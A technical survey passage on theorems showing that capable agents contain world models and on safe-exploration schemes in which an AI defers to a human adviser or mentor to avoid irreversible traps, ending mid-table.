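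Conant and Ashby knew that their result depended on their definitions. They discussed many possible meanings of "model" and remarked that one could make "practically any assertion one likes" and then adjust the definitions until it was true, but they thought their own definition picked out a case worth stating. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a forum post, instead calls the theorem correct but trivial. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, from 2024, says that Conant and Ashby's paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

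### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* identifies a second problem: the regulator sees the state of the system directly, so it can count as a model by copying its input to its output, without inferring anything. Wentworth first gives the regulator some data $X$ instead of the state $S$, and has it maximize expected utility rather than minimize entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then responds identically to any two sets of data that lead to the same posterior, $P(S\mid X)$.

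The regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior, but it could still be a table that lists an action for each possible input, with no model inside. To force it to have a model, Wentworth separates the time when it gets the data from the time when it acts. The regulator sees $X$ and stores some information $M$. It then sees a second input, which determines the decision it faces, and chooses an action using only $M$ and this input.

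For example, suppose a forecaster studies the morning's weather data and writes a note. In the afternoon, using only the note, she must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She should buy it if the probability of rain is higher than the price. If one morning's data imply a 30% chance of rain and another's imply 60%, her notes must differ, because at a price of 50 cents she should buy only in the second case. If two mornings' data both imply 30%, she can write the same note. When any price is possible, the shortest note that always leads to the right decision records only the probability of rain.

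Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. It assumes that for any two different posteriors, the later input can present at least one decision for which they have different optimal actions. If the regulator also acts optimally and stores as little information as possible, $M$ is equivalent to the posterior.

The conclusion depends on both new assumptions. If the forecaster always faces a price of 50 cents, she only needs to store "buy" or "don't buy". If she doesn't have to minimize storage, she can keep the morning's data and never calculate a probability. But the theorem requires an agent to make perfect decisions and use the smallest possible memory, and no real agent is likely to do both.

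Other repairs relax different assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows the outcome to remain random even when the state and the action are known. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They keep a version of Conant and Ashby's intuition by adding an observer who interprets the successful agent. This covers more systems, but the conclusion is weaker because the agent need not store the model that the observer attributes to it.

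### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that the choices of an agent good enough at a wide range of goals reveal the probabilities that govern its world. Their proof doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to have a small memory.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, and the proof makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the transition probabilities don't change over time.
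- The environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state.
- The agent is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

The second assumption excludes traps, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-button environments.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, the agent must satisfy

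$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi').$$

$\delta$ is the agent's *optimality gap*. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ achieves it at least 72% of the time.

Now suppose that a robot at a table tries to grasp a cup, and that each attempt succeeds with some probability $p$. An experimenter wants to learn $p$ without watching any attempts, and gives the robot an either-or goal:

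- either press the left button, then make ten attempts, of which at most $k$ succeed;
- or press the right button, then make ten attempts, of which more than $k$ succeed.

The robot can't change its odds, so the only choice that matters is which button to press. The experimenter repeats the question with $k=0,1,2,\ldots$ and notes the value of $k$ at which the robot switches from right to left. The environment has to be communicating so that the robot can return to the table between attempts.

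If $p=0.3$, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal robot therefore presses the right button for $k=2$ and the left one for $k=3$. The experimenter divides 3 by the ten attempts to estimate $p$ as 0.3. A worse robot, with $\delta=0.5$, may choose the less likely option as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from $k=2$ to $k=4$, which gives a less precise estimate, between 0.2 and 0.4.

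With $m$ attempts, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-\delta)}}\ =\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The two forms agree because $m$ attempts make a goal of depth $n=2m+1$. The first button is one subgoal, and each attempt adds two, one for reaching the table and trying the grasp, and one for the result. For any $\delta$ below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth grows. The experimenter can recover every transition probability by repeating the procedure for each state, action and next state.

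### Is this theorem trivial?

A constant policy doesn't satisfy the assumptions. A robot that always presses the left button does badly whenever the right-hand option is much more likely, and it fails completely when $k=0$ and every attempt is certain to succeed.

The conclusion also fails without long goals. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that are optimal at goals they must achieve with their next step. Whatever such an agent chooses, it could be in a world where its actions don't affect what happens next. Every choice is optimal in such a world, whatever the probabilities of the possible outcomes, so we can't infer those probabilities from the agent's choices.

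It is harder to say whether the assumptions contain the conclusion. The either-or goals are almost direct questions about $p$, and an agent that answers all such questions well obviously has some information about $p$. The theorem shows that a general agent's goals already include these questions, and how precise the answers must be. It is therefore only as strong as the assumption that the agent is competent at all of these goals. A useful agent might not meet that assumption. For example, a robot might be very useful in a kitchen but bad at betting on how many times it will fail.

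Richens and colleagues tested a case where the assumption fails. They built random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simpler version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of training to 0.034 after 10,000. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model develop one anyway.

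The theorem may be useful for safety. Many proposals for checking an AI's plans require an accurate model of its environment, and people may not have one in areas where the AI knows more than they do. A procedure that extracts the model from the AI would help, especially since the guarantee improves as the AI gets better at long tasks.

Rare events are a problem for this use. Suppose an action causes a disaster one time in a thousand, with $\delta=0.1$ and $m=50$. The bound allows an error of 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. Even with an optimal agent, the experimenter would estimate the probability as zero, because the most likely number of disasters in 50 attempts is zero. The estimate would stay at zero until the goals involved about 700 attempts.

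The theorem proves only that the policy contains the model's information. As Richens and colleagues also note, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The information also doesn't settle every question about cause and effect. If two features of the world always change together, the transition probabilities may not reveal which one influences the other. An agent can achieve its goals without knowing this, but it would need to know in order to adapt when the environment itself changes.

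### Random choices and hidden states

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for many systems, because agents often choose actions at random and rarely see everything that matters. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions and proves another theorem that requires competence at fewer goals.

A robot that chooses at random doesn't switch cleanly from one button to the other. The experimenter instead looks at how often it presses each button, and finds the largest $k$ for which it is at least as likely to press right as left. With $m$ attempts, the error is now at most

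$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac1m,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

This requires $\delta<1/2$, whereas any $\delta<1$ was enough for a deterministic agent. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its button, and then does what the chosen option requires, achieves every either-or goal with probability $1/2$. No agent can do better than 1, so the robot's optimality gap is at most $1/2$, but its choices contain no information about $p$. As $\delta$ approaches $1/2$, $L$ grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

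Cifuentes then proves the same bound for agents that don't fully observe their environment. Surprisingly, this includes an agent for which every state looks the same. The bound still holds because the goals refer to the true states. A blind robot must bet on how many of its attempts will succeed, even if it never finds out whether any of them did. After pressing a button, it can move at random, since this will eventually bring it to the table and make it try the grasp. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and the right choice depends on $p$.

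The theorem therefore assumes that the agent is good at achieving goals even when it may not be able to tell whether it has achieved them. Cifuentes points out that the result fails when the goals refer only to observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at all such goals without knowing anything about the underlying states. Also, random movement is good enough only because the goals have no deadline, and a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false.

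Cifuentes's last theorem reduces the number of goals. A single either-or goal about 50 attempts covers $2^{50}$ possible sequences of successes and failures, about a million billion. Each new goal has only two alternatives: press left and then succeed $r$ times in a row, or press right and then fail $q$ times in a row. An optimal agent presses left when $p^r>(1-p)^q$. With $p=0.3$, it prefers one success to four failures in a row, since $0.7^4=0.24$, but prefers three failures in a row to one success, since $0.7^3=0.34$. The experimenter can work out from these two choices that $p$ lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

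This theorem applies only to deterministic agents that see the state. It also makes competence harder to check. In the original either-or goals, one option always has a probability of at least $1/2$, but a long run of successes or failures may be extremely unlikely. With $p=0.5$, the probability of sixteen failures in a row is 1 in 65,536. The theorem requires the agent to be nearly optimal even at goals that are almost never achieved, and an agent rewarded only for success would have little chance to learn them.

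### Comparing the bounds

The papers define $n$ differently. In the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, it is the depth of the goal. In Cifuentes's theorem about random choices, it is the number of attempts, and the depth is $2n+1$, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. Mistakenly putting 101 into both formulas would give bounds of 0.075 and 0.079, as if random choices made almost no difference. In Cifuentes's theorem with fewer goals, the depth is $6n+1$ for an agent that isn't optimal, so $n$ can be at most 16 at a depth of 101.

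The table compares the bounds for a transition probability of 0.5, an optimality gap of 0.1 and a depth of 101.

| Theorem | Agent | Goals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic, sees the state | All goals up to this depth | 0.075 |
| Cifuentes, random choices | May choose at random, may not see the state | All goals up to this depth | 0.12 |
| Cifuentes, fewer goals | Deterministic, sees the state | Goals with two alternatives | More than 0.5 |

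The last bound is useless at this depth, since guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Cifuentes presents the theorem as an improvement because its error shrinks like $\log n/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. With the constants in the proof, its bound doesn't become tighter than the first one in this example until the depth is in the tens of thousands. For an optimal agent, the original proof already gave an error of order $1/n$, which is slightly better. The theorem's main advantage is that it requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals.

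The difference between 0.075 and 0.12 comes partly from the proofs, which use different inequalities. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly for these numbers shows that a deterministic agent must switch at $k=25$, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.5. An agent that chooses at random leads to an estimate of 0.48, so the actual errors are 0 and 0.02. Randomness does increase the error, but in this case by much less than the bounds suggest.

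### Average competence and memory

All of these theorems require competence at every goal in some family. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent's average optimality gap over the either-or goals, $\bar\delta$, is small. The agent may choose at random but must see the state. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and $1/2$, the average error over all transitions is at most

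$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}+\bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}+O\!\left(\frac1m\right).$$

The parameter $\gamma$ separates clear cases from near ties. If the two options have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one a fifth of the time succeeds with probability 0.68 rather than 0.8, a relative gap of 15%. A small gap therefore limits how often the agent can choose wrongly in clear cases. In a near tie, a wrong choice barely lowers the probability of success, so the gap is little evidence of how often the agent makes one.

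In the example with 50 attempts and $\bar\delta=0.1$, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives about 0.39, plus the last term. More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, so the bound never falls below $\bar\delta$. This is because an agent could fail at every goal concerning one tenth of the transitions and be perfect at the rest. Its average gap would be 0.1, and we could learn nothing about that tenth from its choices, however long the goals were.

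Nayebi also considers agents that don't see the whole state, and argues that low regret then doesn't generally reveal the transition probabilities. This is compatible with Cifuentes's result because the goals are different. Nayebi's tests concern what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose that two machines have different mechanisms but their lamps always flash with the same probabilities. An agent can predict those probabilities perfectly without knowing which machine it has. Cifuentes's goals, however, could depend on the mechanism itself.

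Nayebi instead proves that if two histories lead to clearly different predictions on the tests, an agent that does well on average must remember them differently. This is close to Wentworth's conclusion about the forecaster's note, but the agent no longer has to be optimal.

Two papers from June 2026 weaken other assumptions. In the theorems about reading a model from choices, the experimenter tells the agent its goal and compares its responses to different goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that isn't told its task and sees only its own history, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory. General agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* groups goals by the transition they depend on and gives a separate guarantee for each group. An agent can then have an accurate model of the parts of the world it handles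 well, even if it is incompetent elsewhere.

In all these results, the content of the model depends on the tasks. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. For example, a forecaster who always faces the same price does not need a probability, however many correct decisions she makes.

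## Weaker assumptions about the human adviser

The theorems of Richens and colleagues assume there are no traps. An agent that may face traps needs information it can't safely gather by itself, and in Kosoy's work this information comes from a human adviser. The three learning schemes that illustrate her method differ in how good this adviser has to be.

### An adviser whose likeliest action is the best

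Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that, in every round, either acts or lets the adviser act and watches. The agent knows neither its environment nor the reward function, while the adviser knows both. The adviser may make mistakes, but costly mistakes must be rare. For every history $h$ and action $a$, the adviser's probability $\alpha(a\mid h)$ of taking the action must satisfy

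$$\alpha(a\mid h)\;\le\;e^{-\beta\,[V(h)-Q(h,a)]}\;\max_{a^*}\alpha(a^*\mid h).$$

Here $V(h)$ is the most reward anyone could still get after $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ is the most they could get after also taking action $a$. Both lie between 0 and 1. $\beta$ measures how rational the adviser is. If $a$ is the most likely action, the maximum on the right is the probability of $a$, so the inequality holds only if $Q(h,a)=V(h)$. The adviser's most likely action is therefore always optimal.

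Let $t$ be the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter to it. Kosoy proves that if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, the agent's loss compared with the best policy approaches zero as $t$ grows. The proof assumes that one of a countable list of hypotheses is true.

Her example has three buttons: a trap that ends all reward, an idle button that does nothing, and a good button that gives a reward of 1. Take $t=1000$ and $\beta=t^{2/3}=100$, which is at the limit of what the theorem allows. The trap loses all the reward, so the adviser may press it at most $e^{-100}$ times as often as the good button. Pressing the idle button loses only a thousandth of the total, so the adviser needs to press the good button only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times as often as the idle one. Such an adviser earns little more than half the available reward. The agent does better by delegating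 until it can tell which button the adviser presses most, then pressing that one itself.

A commenter objected that this adviser gives every action some probability, so an agent that relies on it will sometimes fall into the trap and lose an amount proportional to $t$. Kosoy replied that the objection holds for a fixed policy, but in her theorem both the agent's policy and the adviser's depend on $t$, and the chance of falling into the trap vanishes as $t$ grows. To satisfy the assumption, a person would therefore have to be more careful when the AI planned further ahead.

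Another comment explains where $t^{2/3}$ comes from. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than $t^{-1/3}/\beta$, which adds up to about $t^{2/3}/\beta$ over $t$ rounds. It delegates about $t^{2/3}$ times and loses about $1/\beta$ each time, for the same total. If $\beta=t$, a plausible value when rewards depend only on what has just happened, each total is about $t^{-1/3}$, or 0.1 for a horizon of 1,000 rounds.

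The adviser must also, in some sense, know the true environment. Kosoy calls this unrealistic and proves a second result for an adviser who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, the agent does as well as possible according to the adviser's beliefs.

### An adviser who is merely sane

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the subject of Kosoy's 2019 paper, the adviser's most likely action no longer has to be the best one. The environment is now a Markov decision process $M$. Besides its ordinary actions, the agent has a delegation action $\bot$, which lets the adviser pick an ordinary action for it. The adviser's action affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both this action and the new state.

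The assumption about the adviser uses two sets of actions. $\mathcal A^0_M(s)$ contains the actions that avoid traps in state $s$, meaning those that lose no value in the limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. $\mathcal A^\star_M(s)$ contains the actions that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. An adviser with policy $\upsilon$ is *$\epsilon$-sane* if, in every state $s$,

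- every action that $\upsilon$ might take is in $\mathcal A^0_M(s)$, and
- $\upsilon$ takes some action in $\mathcal A^\star_M(s)$ with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

In the three-button example, a sane adviser could press the idle button 90% of the time and the good one 10%. An agent that copied the adviser's most common action would do nothing forever. The new agent can do better because it observes the rewards. It waits for the adviser to press the good button, which takes ten rounds on average, and then learns that this button is safe and rewarding.

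Weakening the assumptions about the adviser requires stronger assumptions elsewhere. The agent must now see rewards, and its environment must be a Markov decision process, neither of which the earlier agent required. The new adviser must also be better than the old one in one respect, because a sane adviser never presses the trap button, while the earlier adviser could press it with a tiny probability.

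### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves, and the adviser is $\epsilon$-sane under all of them. The algorithm has two parameters, an interval length $T$ and a threshold $\eta$:

1. Give all $N$ hypotheses equal probability.
2. At the start of every interval of $T$ rounds, draw one hypothesis at random, using the current probabilities.
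3. In each round, look up an action that is optimal under this hypothesis and that the adviser would take with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Take it if, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take it in the present state. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the adviser's action.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\eta$. If the hypothesis drawn in step 2 is among them, spend the rest of the interval on actions that the adviser might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegate when there are none.

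Steps 1, 2 and 4 amount to Thompson sampling, which by itself falls into traps. Step 3 prevents this. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real adviser might take, and a sane adviser takes only safe actions. The agent need not have seen the adviser act in the same state before, because what it learns about the hypotheses in one state carries over to others.

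Without step 5, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the agent delegating for a very long time. Discarding it is risky because it might be true, but the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$. To handle this risk in the proof, Kosoy imagines a signal that reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to discard it, bounds the regret in that imaginary setting, and then bounds how much the real setting can differ from it.

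The agent can't delegate forever, because delegations are informative. In step 3 it delegates only if the hypothesis it drew gives the adviser a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking some action, while another remaining hypothesis gives that action probability zero. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least $\eta$, so the adviser's choice provides information at least proportional to $\eta\epsilon$. The agent's uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most about $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

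### The theorem

For $N\ge2$ and $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the agent's regret, averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, is at most a constant $C$ times the sum of four terms:

- $N\eta$, for the risk of discarding the truth
- $\bar{\mathfrak t}/T$, for the cost of changing plans between intervals
- $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)\ln N/\eta}$, for the reward lost while acting on wrong hypotheses
- $\bigl(|\mathcal A|+1/\epsilon\bigr)\,T(1-\gamma)\ln N/\eta^2$, for the cost of delegation

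Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of ordinary actions, and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost.

Longer intervals reduce the cost of changing plans but raise the two costs after it. A lower threshold makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but the agent then delegates more. Kosoy balances these effects by letting $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so that all four terms shrink at the same rate. Whichever hypothesis is true, the regret is then less than

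$$C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},\qquad \Xi=\Bigl(N^6\,\ln N\,\bigl(\tfrac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\bigr)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\Bigr)^{1/4}.$$

If $D$ is the total number of delegations, then for every $K$

$$\Pr[D>K]\;\le\;C\left(\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}+\frac1K\Bigl(\frac{N^6(\ln N)^3}{1-\gamma}\bigl(\tfrac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\bigr)^3\Bigr)^{1/4}\right).$$

The number of delegations therefore grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, far more slowly than the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

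The regret also shrinks slowly. At a discount factor of 0.999, $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is 0.18. At 0.999999, which makes the agent's horizon a thousand times longer, it is still 0.03. Halving it requires a horizon 16 times longer.

The other factor, $\Xi$, can be large. Regret never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when the horizon is longer than $C^4\,\Xi^4$. If $C=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\bar{\mathfrak t}=1$ and there are two actions, the horizon must exceed about 1,060 rounds with two hypotheses and 55 million with ten. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

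An agent that always delegated would never fall into a trap, but it wouldn't meet the theorem's bound, because it can't improve on its adviser. If there are ten levers, all safe, and only one gives a reward, an adviser who pulls levers at random is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1, yet gets only a tenth of the possible reward. An agent that always delegates to this adviser has a regret of 0.9 however far ahead it looks, while the theorem's bound approaches zero. The guarantee therefore requires an agent that learns to act alone and eventually does better than its adviser.

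### What the theorem still assumes

MIRI's *New paper* (2019), the announcement of the result, says that these models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". The main ones are:

- There are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.
- One of the hypotheses correctly describes both the world and the adviser.
- The agent sees the current state and knows the reward for each state.
- The adviser can take the same actions as the agent and is sane in every state.
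- The designer knows the discount factor in advance, because $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it.

MIRI also mentions two results that the paper leaves out. Under further assumptions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its rewards or advice, and the adviser can't cause such tampering.

The other result removes a limitation of sane advisers. Suppose a building has a 1% chance of burning down every hour until somebody repairs the wiring. Every hour of delay loses long-run value, so a sane adviser must already be doing the repair in the best possible way. An AI that needs such an adviser is of little use against disasters. Kosoy's variant for *catastrophe mitigation* lets the adviser lose long-run value with a small probability, and the agent can then prevent catastrophes that the adviser couldn't prevent alone.

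Kosoy has suggested weakening the assumption further by keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the adviser's. If the adviser loses long-run value only slowly, so does any agent that behaves similarly enough. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that a related safeguard, penalizing an agent for departing from a trusted policy, can fail when the agent has only a Bayesian model that predicts the trusted behaviour. A proof about agents that stay close to the adviser would therefore need a further argument to cover agents that stay close to their own model of the adviser.

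### Forecasts instead of good behaviour

In Kosoy's third scheme, *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning* (2021), a user working on a task shares a single output channel, such as a keyboard, with the AI. At every step, the user reports how likely they are to succeed or fail, and when, if the AI gives no more help. For example, the user might report a 0.01% chance of succeeding in the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work. The AI then either acts or lets the user act.

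The AI learns what the user tends to do by watching them, and it learns which actions turned out well from the later reports. For instance, if the forecast improves whenever the user runs a certain test, the user should probably run that test more often.

The scheme is named after the principle it aims to satisfy, which is that the AI shouldn't make things worse, according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user worked alone. This aim is more modest than near-optimal reward, and it allows for a user who sometimes takes fatal risks, because the user working alone would also take those risks.

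Kosoy describes the assumptions as even weaker than those of delegative reinforcement learning. They demand less of the user's actions, but the user must now make calibrated forecasts, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A surgeon might never make a fatal mistake and still be very bad at estimating the odds of success. Such a person could be a sane adviser but would be a poor user for this scheme. The forecasts are also hard to check because they concern what would happen without further help from the AI, which nobody can observe once the AI helps.

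The forecasts solve a problem that arises when an AI tries to improve on the user's actions without straying far from what the user might do. Suppose the AI picks at random from the best tenth of the user's likely actions. This makes no single action more than ten times as likely as before, but over six steps it can make some sequences of actions, including dangerous ones, a million times as likely. Kosoy argues that the AI can use the user's reports, which already estimate how the whole task will end, rather than build a long plan from many such choices.

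### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

All three of Kosoy's schemes rely on Bayesian reasoning about a set of hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced this with a simpler rule, under which the agent asks for help when its situation isn't similar enough to any it has already asked about.

At each step $t$, the agent receives an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation. It chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who plays the part of Kosoy's adviser and follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret after $T$ steps is

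$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total regret to approach zero, whereas learning theorists usually require this only of the average regret per step. The usual standard would allow a risk of $1/T$ at every step, which for large $T$ leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving all $T$ steps. They also require the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

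The mentor doesn't have to be safe or optimal, because the agent only has to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The agent also never sees the payoffs. In real life, people can see whether a disaster happened but rarely know how likely it was.

What the agent has instead is *local generalization*. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

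In other words, doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be almost as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, using the old advice adds at most 0.01 to the probability of a catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far its situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

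Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone isn't enough: if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent must therefore also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

Whether a class of policies is simple enough depends on how the inputs are chosen. Suppose the mentor operates on every spot larger than some cutoff, and the agent has to learn the cutoff. An adversary can keep presenting sizes between the largest spot the mentor has left alone and the smallest one the mentor has operated on, so the agent may go on making mistakes forever. A class has finite *Littlestone dimension* if no adversary can do this, so the class of cutoffs has infinite Littlestone dimension. It does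 have finite *VC dimension*, a weaker condition under which the policies can't produce every pattern of answers on arbitrarily large sets of inputs. That is enough if the inputs are *$\sigma$-smooth*, which means that the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for each input, and no region may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed baseline. The adversary then can't concentrate the inputs ever more tightly around the cutoff.

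If the class meets either condition, an agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking the mentor for help less and less often. These are the same conditions under which an agent can learn when no mistake is catastrophic.

### Three reductions for an infinite state space

An agent could satisfy this guarantee without doing anything useful, because the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) added rewards in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their environment is a Markov decision process that is never reset and may have infinitely many states and irreversible changes. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. If the mentor avoids a trap at the first step and the agent doesn't, the agent's regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards.

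The assumption about similarity now concerns the probabilities $P$ of the next state:

$$\lVert P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\rVert_{TV}\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert,$$

where the left side is the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the probability of any set of next states. The agent must again know a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's.

The proof makes a standard learning algorithm safe in three steps, called reductions, that each turn a harder problem into an easier one.

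**From constant to occasional feedback.** An algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action by seeing the right answer after every prediction can also learn from answers revealed only on randomly chosen steps, $k$ out of $T$ on average. If its regret over $k$ steps with constant feedback is at most $R(k)$, its regret over all $T$ steps with occasional feedback is at most $(T/k)\,R(k)$. For example, if an algorithm makes at most five mistakes in 1,000 steps with constant feedback, it would make at most about 50 in 10,000 steps when it sees the answer on about 1,000 of them.

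To limit the risk from wrong predictions, the agent follows this algorithm's prediction only if the mentor has chosen the same action in some earlier state within a distance $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Each wrong prediction it follows raises the risk of catastrophe by at most $L\varepsilon$. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, 50 mistakes add at most 0.05 to the total risk.

The safety bound also gives a bound on lost reward, with no further changes to the agent. Let $R$ now be the bound on the total added risk. For any set $X$ of states and any later time, let the payoff of an action be the probability of being in $X$ at that time if the mentor takes over after the action. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour is the same whichever set we choose, and the bound holds for all such sets at once. The agent's probability of reaching any good set of states is therefore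 at most $R$ below the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so over $T$ steps this difference reduces total reward by at most $TR$. In the example, this loss is at most 500 out of 10,000, or 0.05 per step, plus a smaller amount for choosing worse actions in the same states.

With suitable choices of $k$ and $\varepsilon$, both the total regret and the number of questions grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

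apart from constants and a logarithm. Divided by $T$, this is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. When one number describes a state, it is $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as in Kosoy's theorem, and a million steps bring it down to 0.03. With ten numbers it is still 0.53 after a million steps, and it doesn't reach 0.1 until $10^{22}$ steps.

The rate is so slow because the agent has to cover the space with questions. Covering a line of length 1 with questions 0.001 apart takes about a thousand questions, but covering a ten-dimensional unit cube at that spacing takes about $10^{30}$. Permanent mistakes don't make this rate any worse once a mentor is available. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces where every mistake is recoverable.

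### Comparing the two lines of work

Plaut and colleagues describe their theorem as the first of its kind for infinite state spaces with irreversible changes. It does not require Kosoy's finite lists of states and hypotheses, knowledge of the rewards, or an adviser that never enters a trap. But its agent only has to do as well as the mentor. If the mentor always pulls a lever that gives a tenth of the maximum reward, an agent that does the same has no regret, whereas Kosoy's agent would have to find the best lever.

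Kosoy's agent also needs help far less often. Ignoring constants, it delegates about 32 times over a horizon of a million rounds, while the other agent asks for help about 32,000 times even in one dimension. Kosoy's agent needs less help because it starts with a list of hypotheses, and a few observations can rule out most of a short list. Her regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$. Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states, but that number doesn't appear in the bound, except perhaps indirectly through $\bar{\mathfrak t}$.

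The agent that relies on similarity must be able to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. It must also see the whole state, and one part of the algorithm takes a lot of computation. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

They also hope to do without a mentor, since one may not always be available. People become more careful about food after serious food poisoning, even without an expert's advice, but the model doesn't include learning from near misses like this. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor. It proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve, then gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret vanishes when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. An agent can therefore sometimes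 do without help, but this result no longer allows arbitrary inputs.

The table lists what each step dropped and what it required instead. Only the step that adds rewards demands essentially the same of the adviser as before. Most of the others replace one assumption with another, so a later theorem does not necessarily cover every case that an earlier one did.

| Step | Dropped or weakened | Added | Paid |
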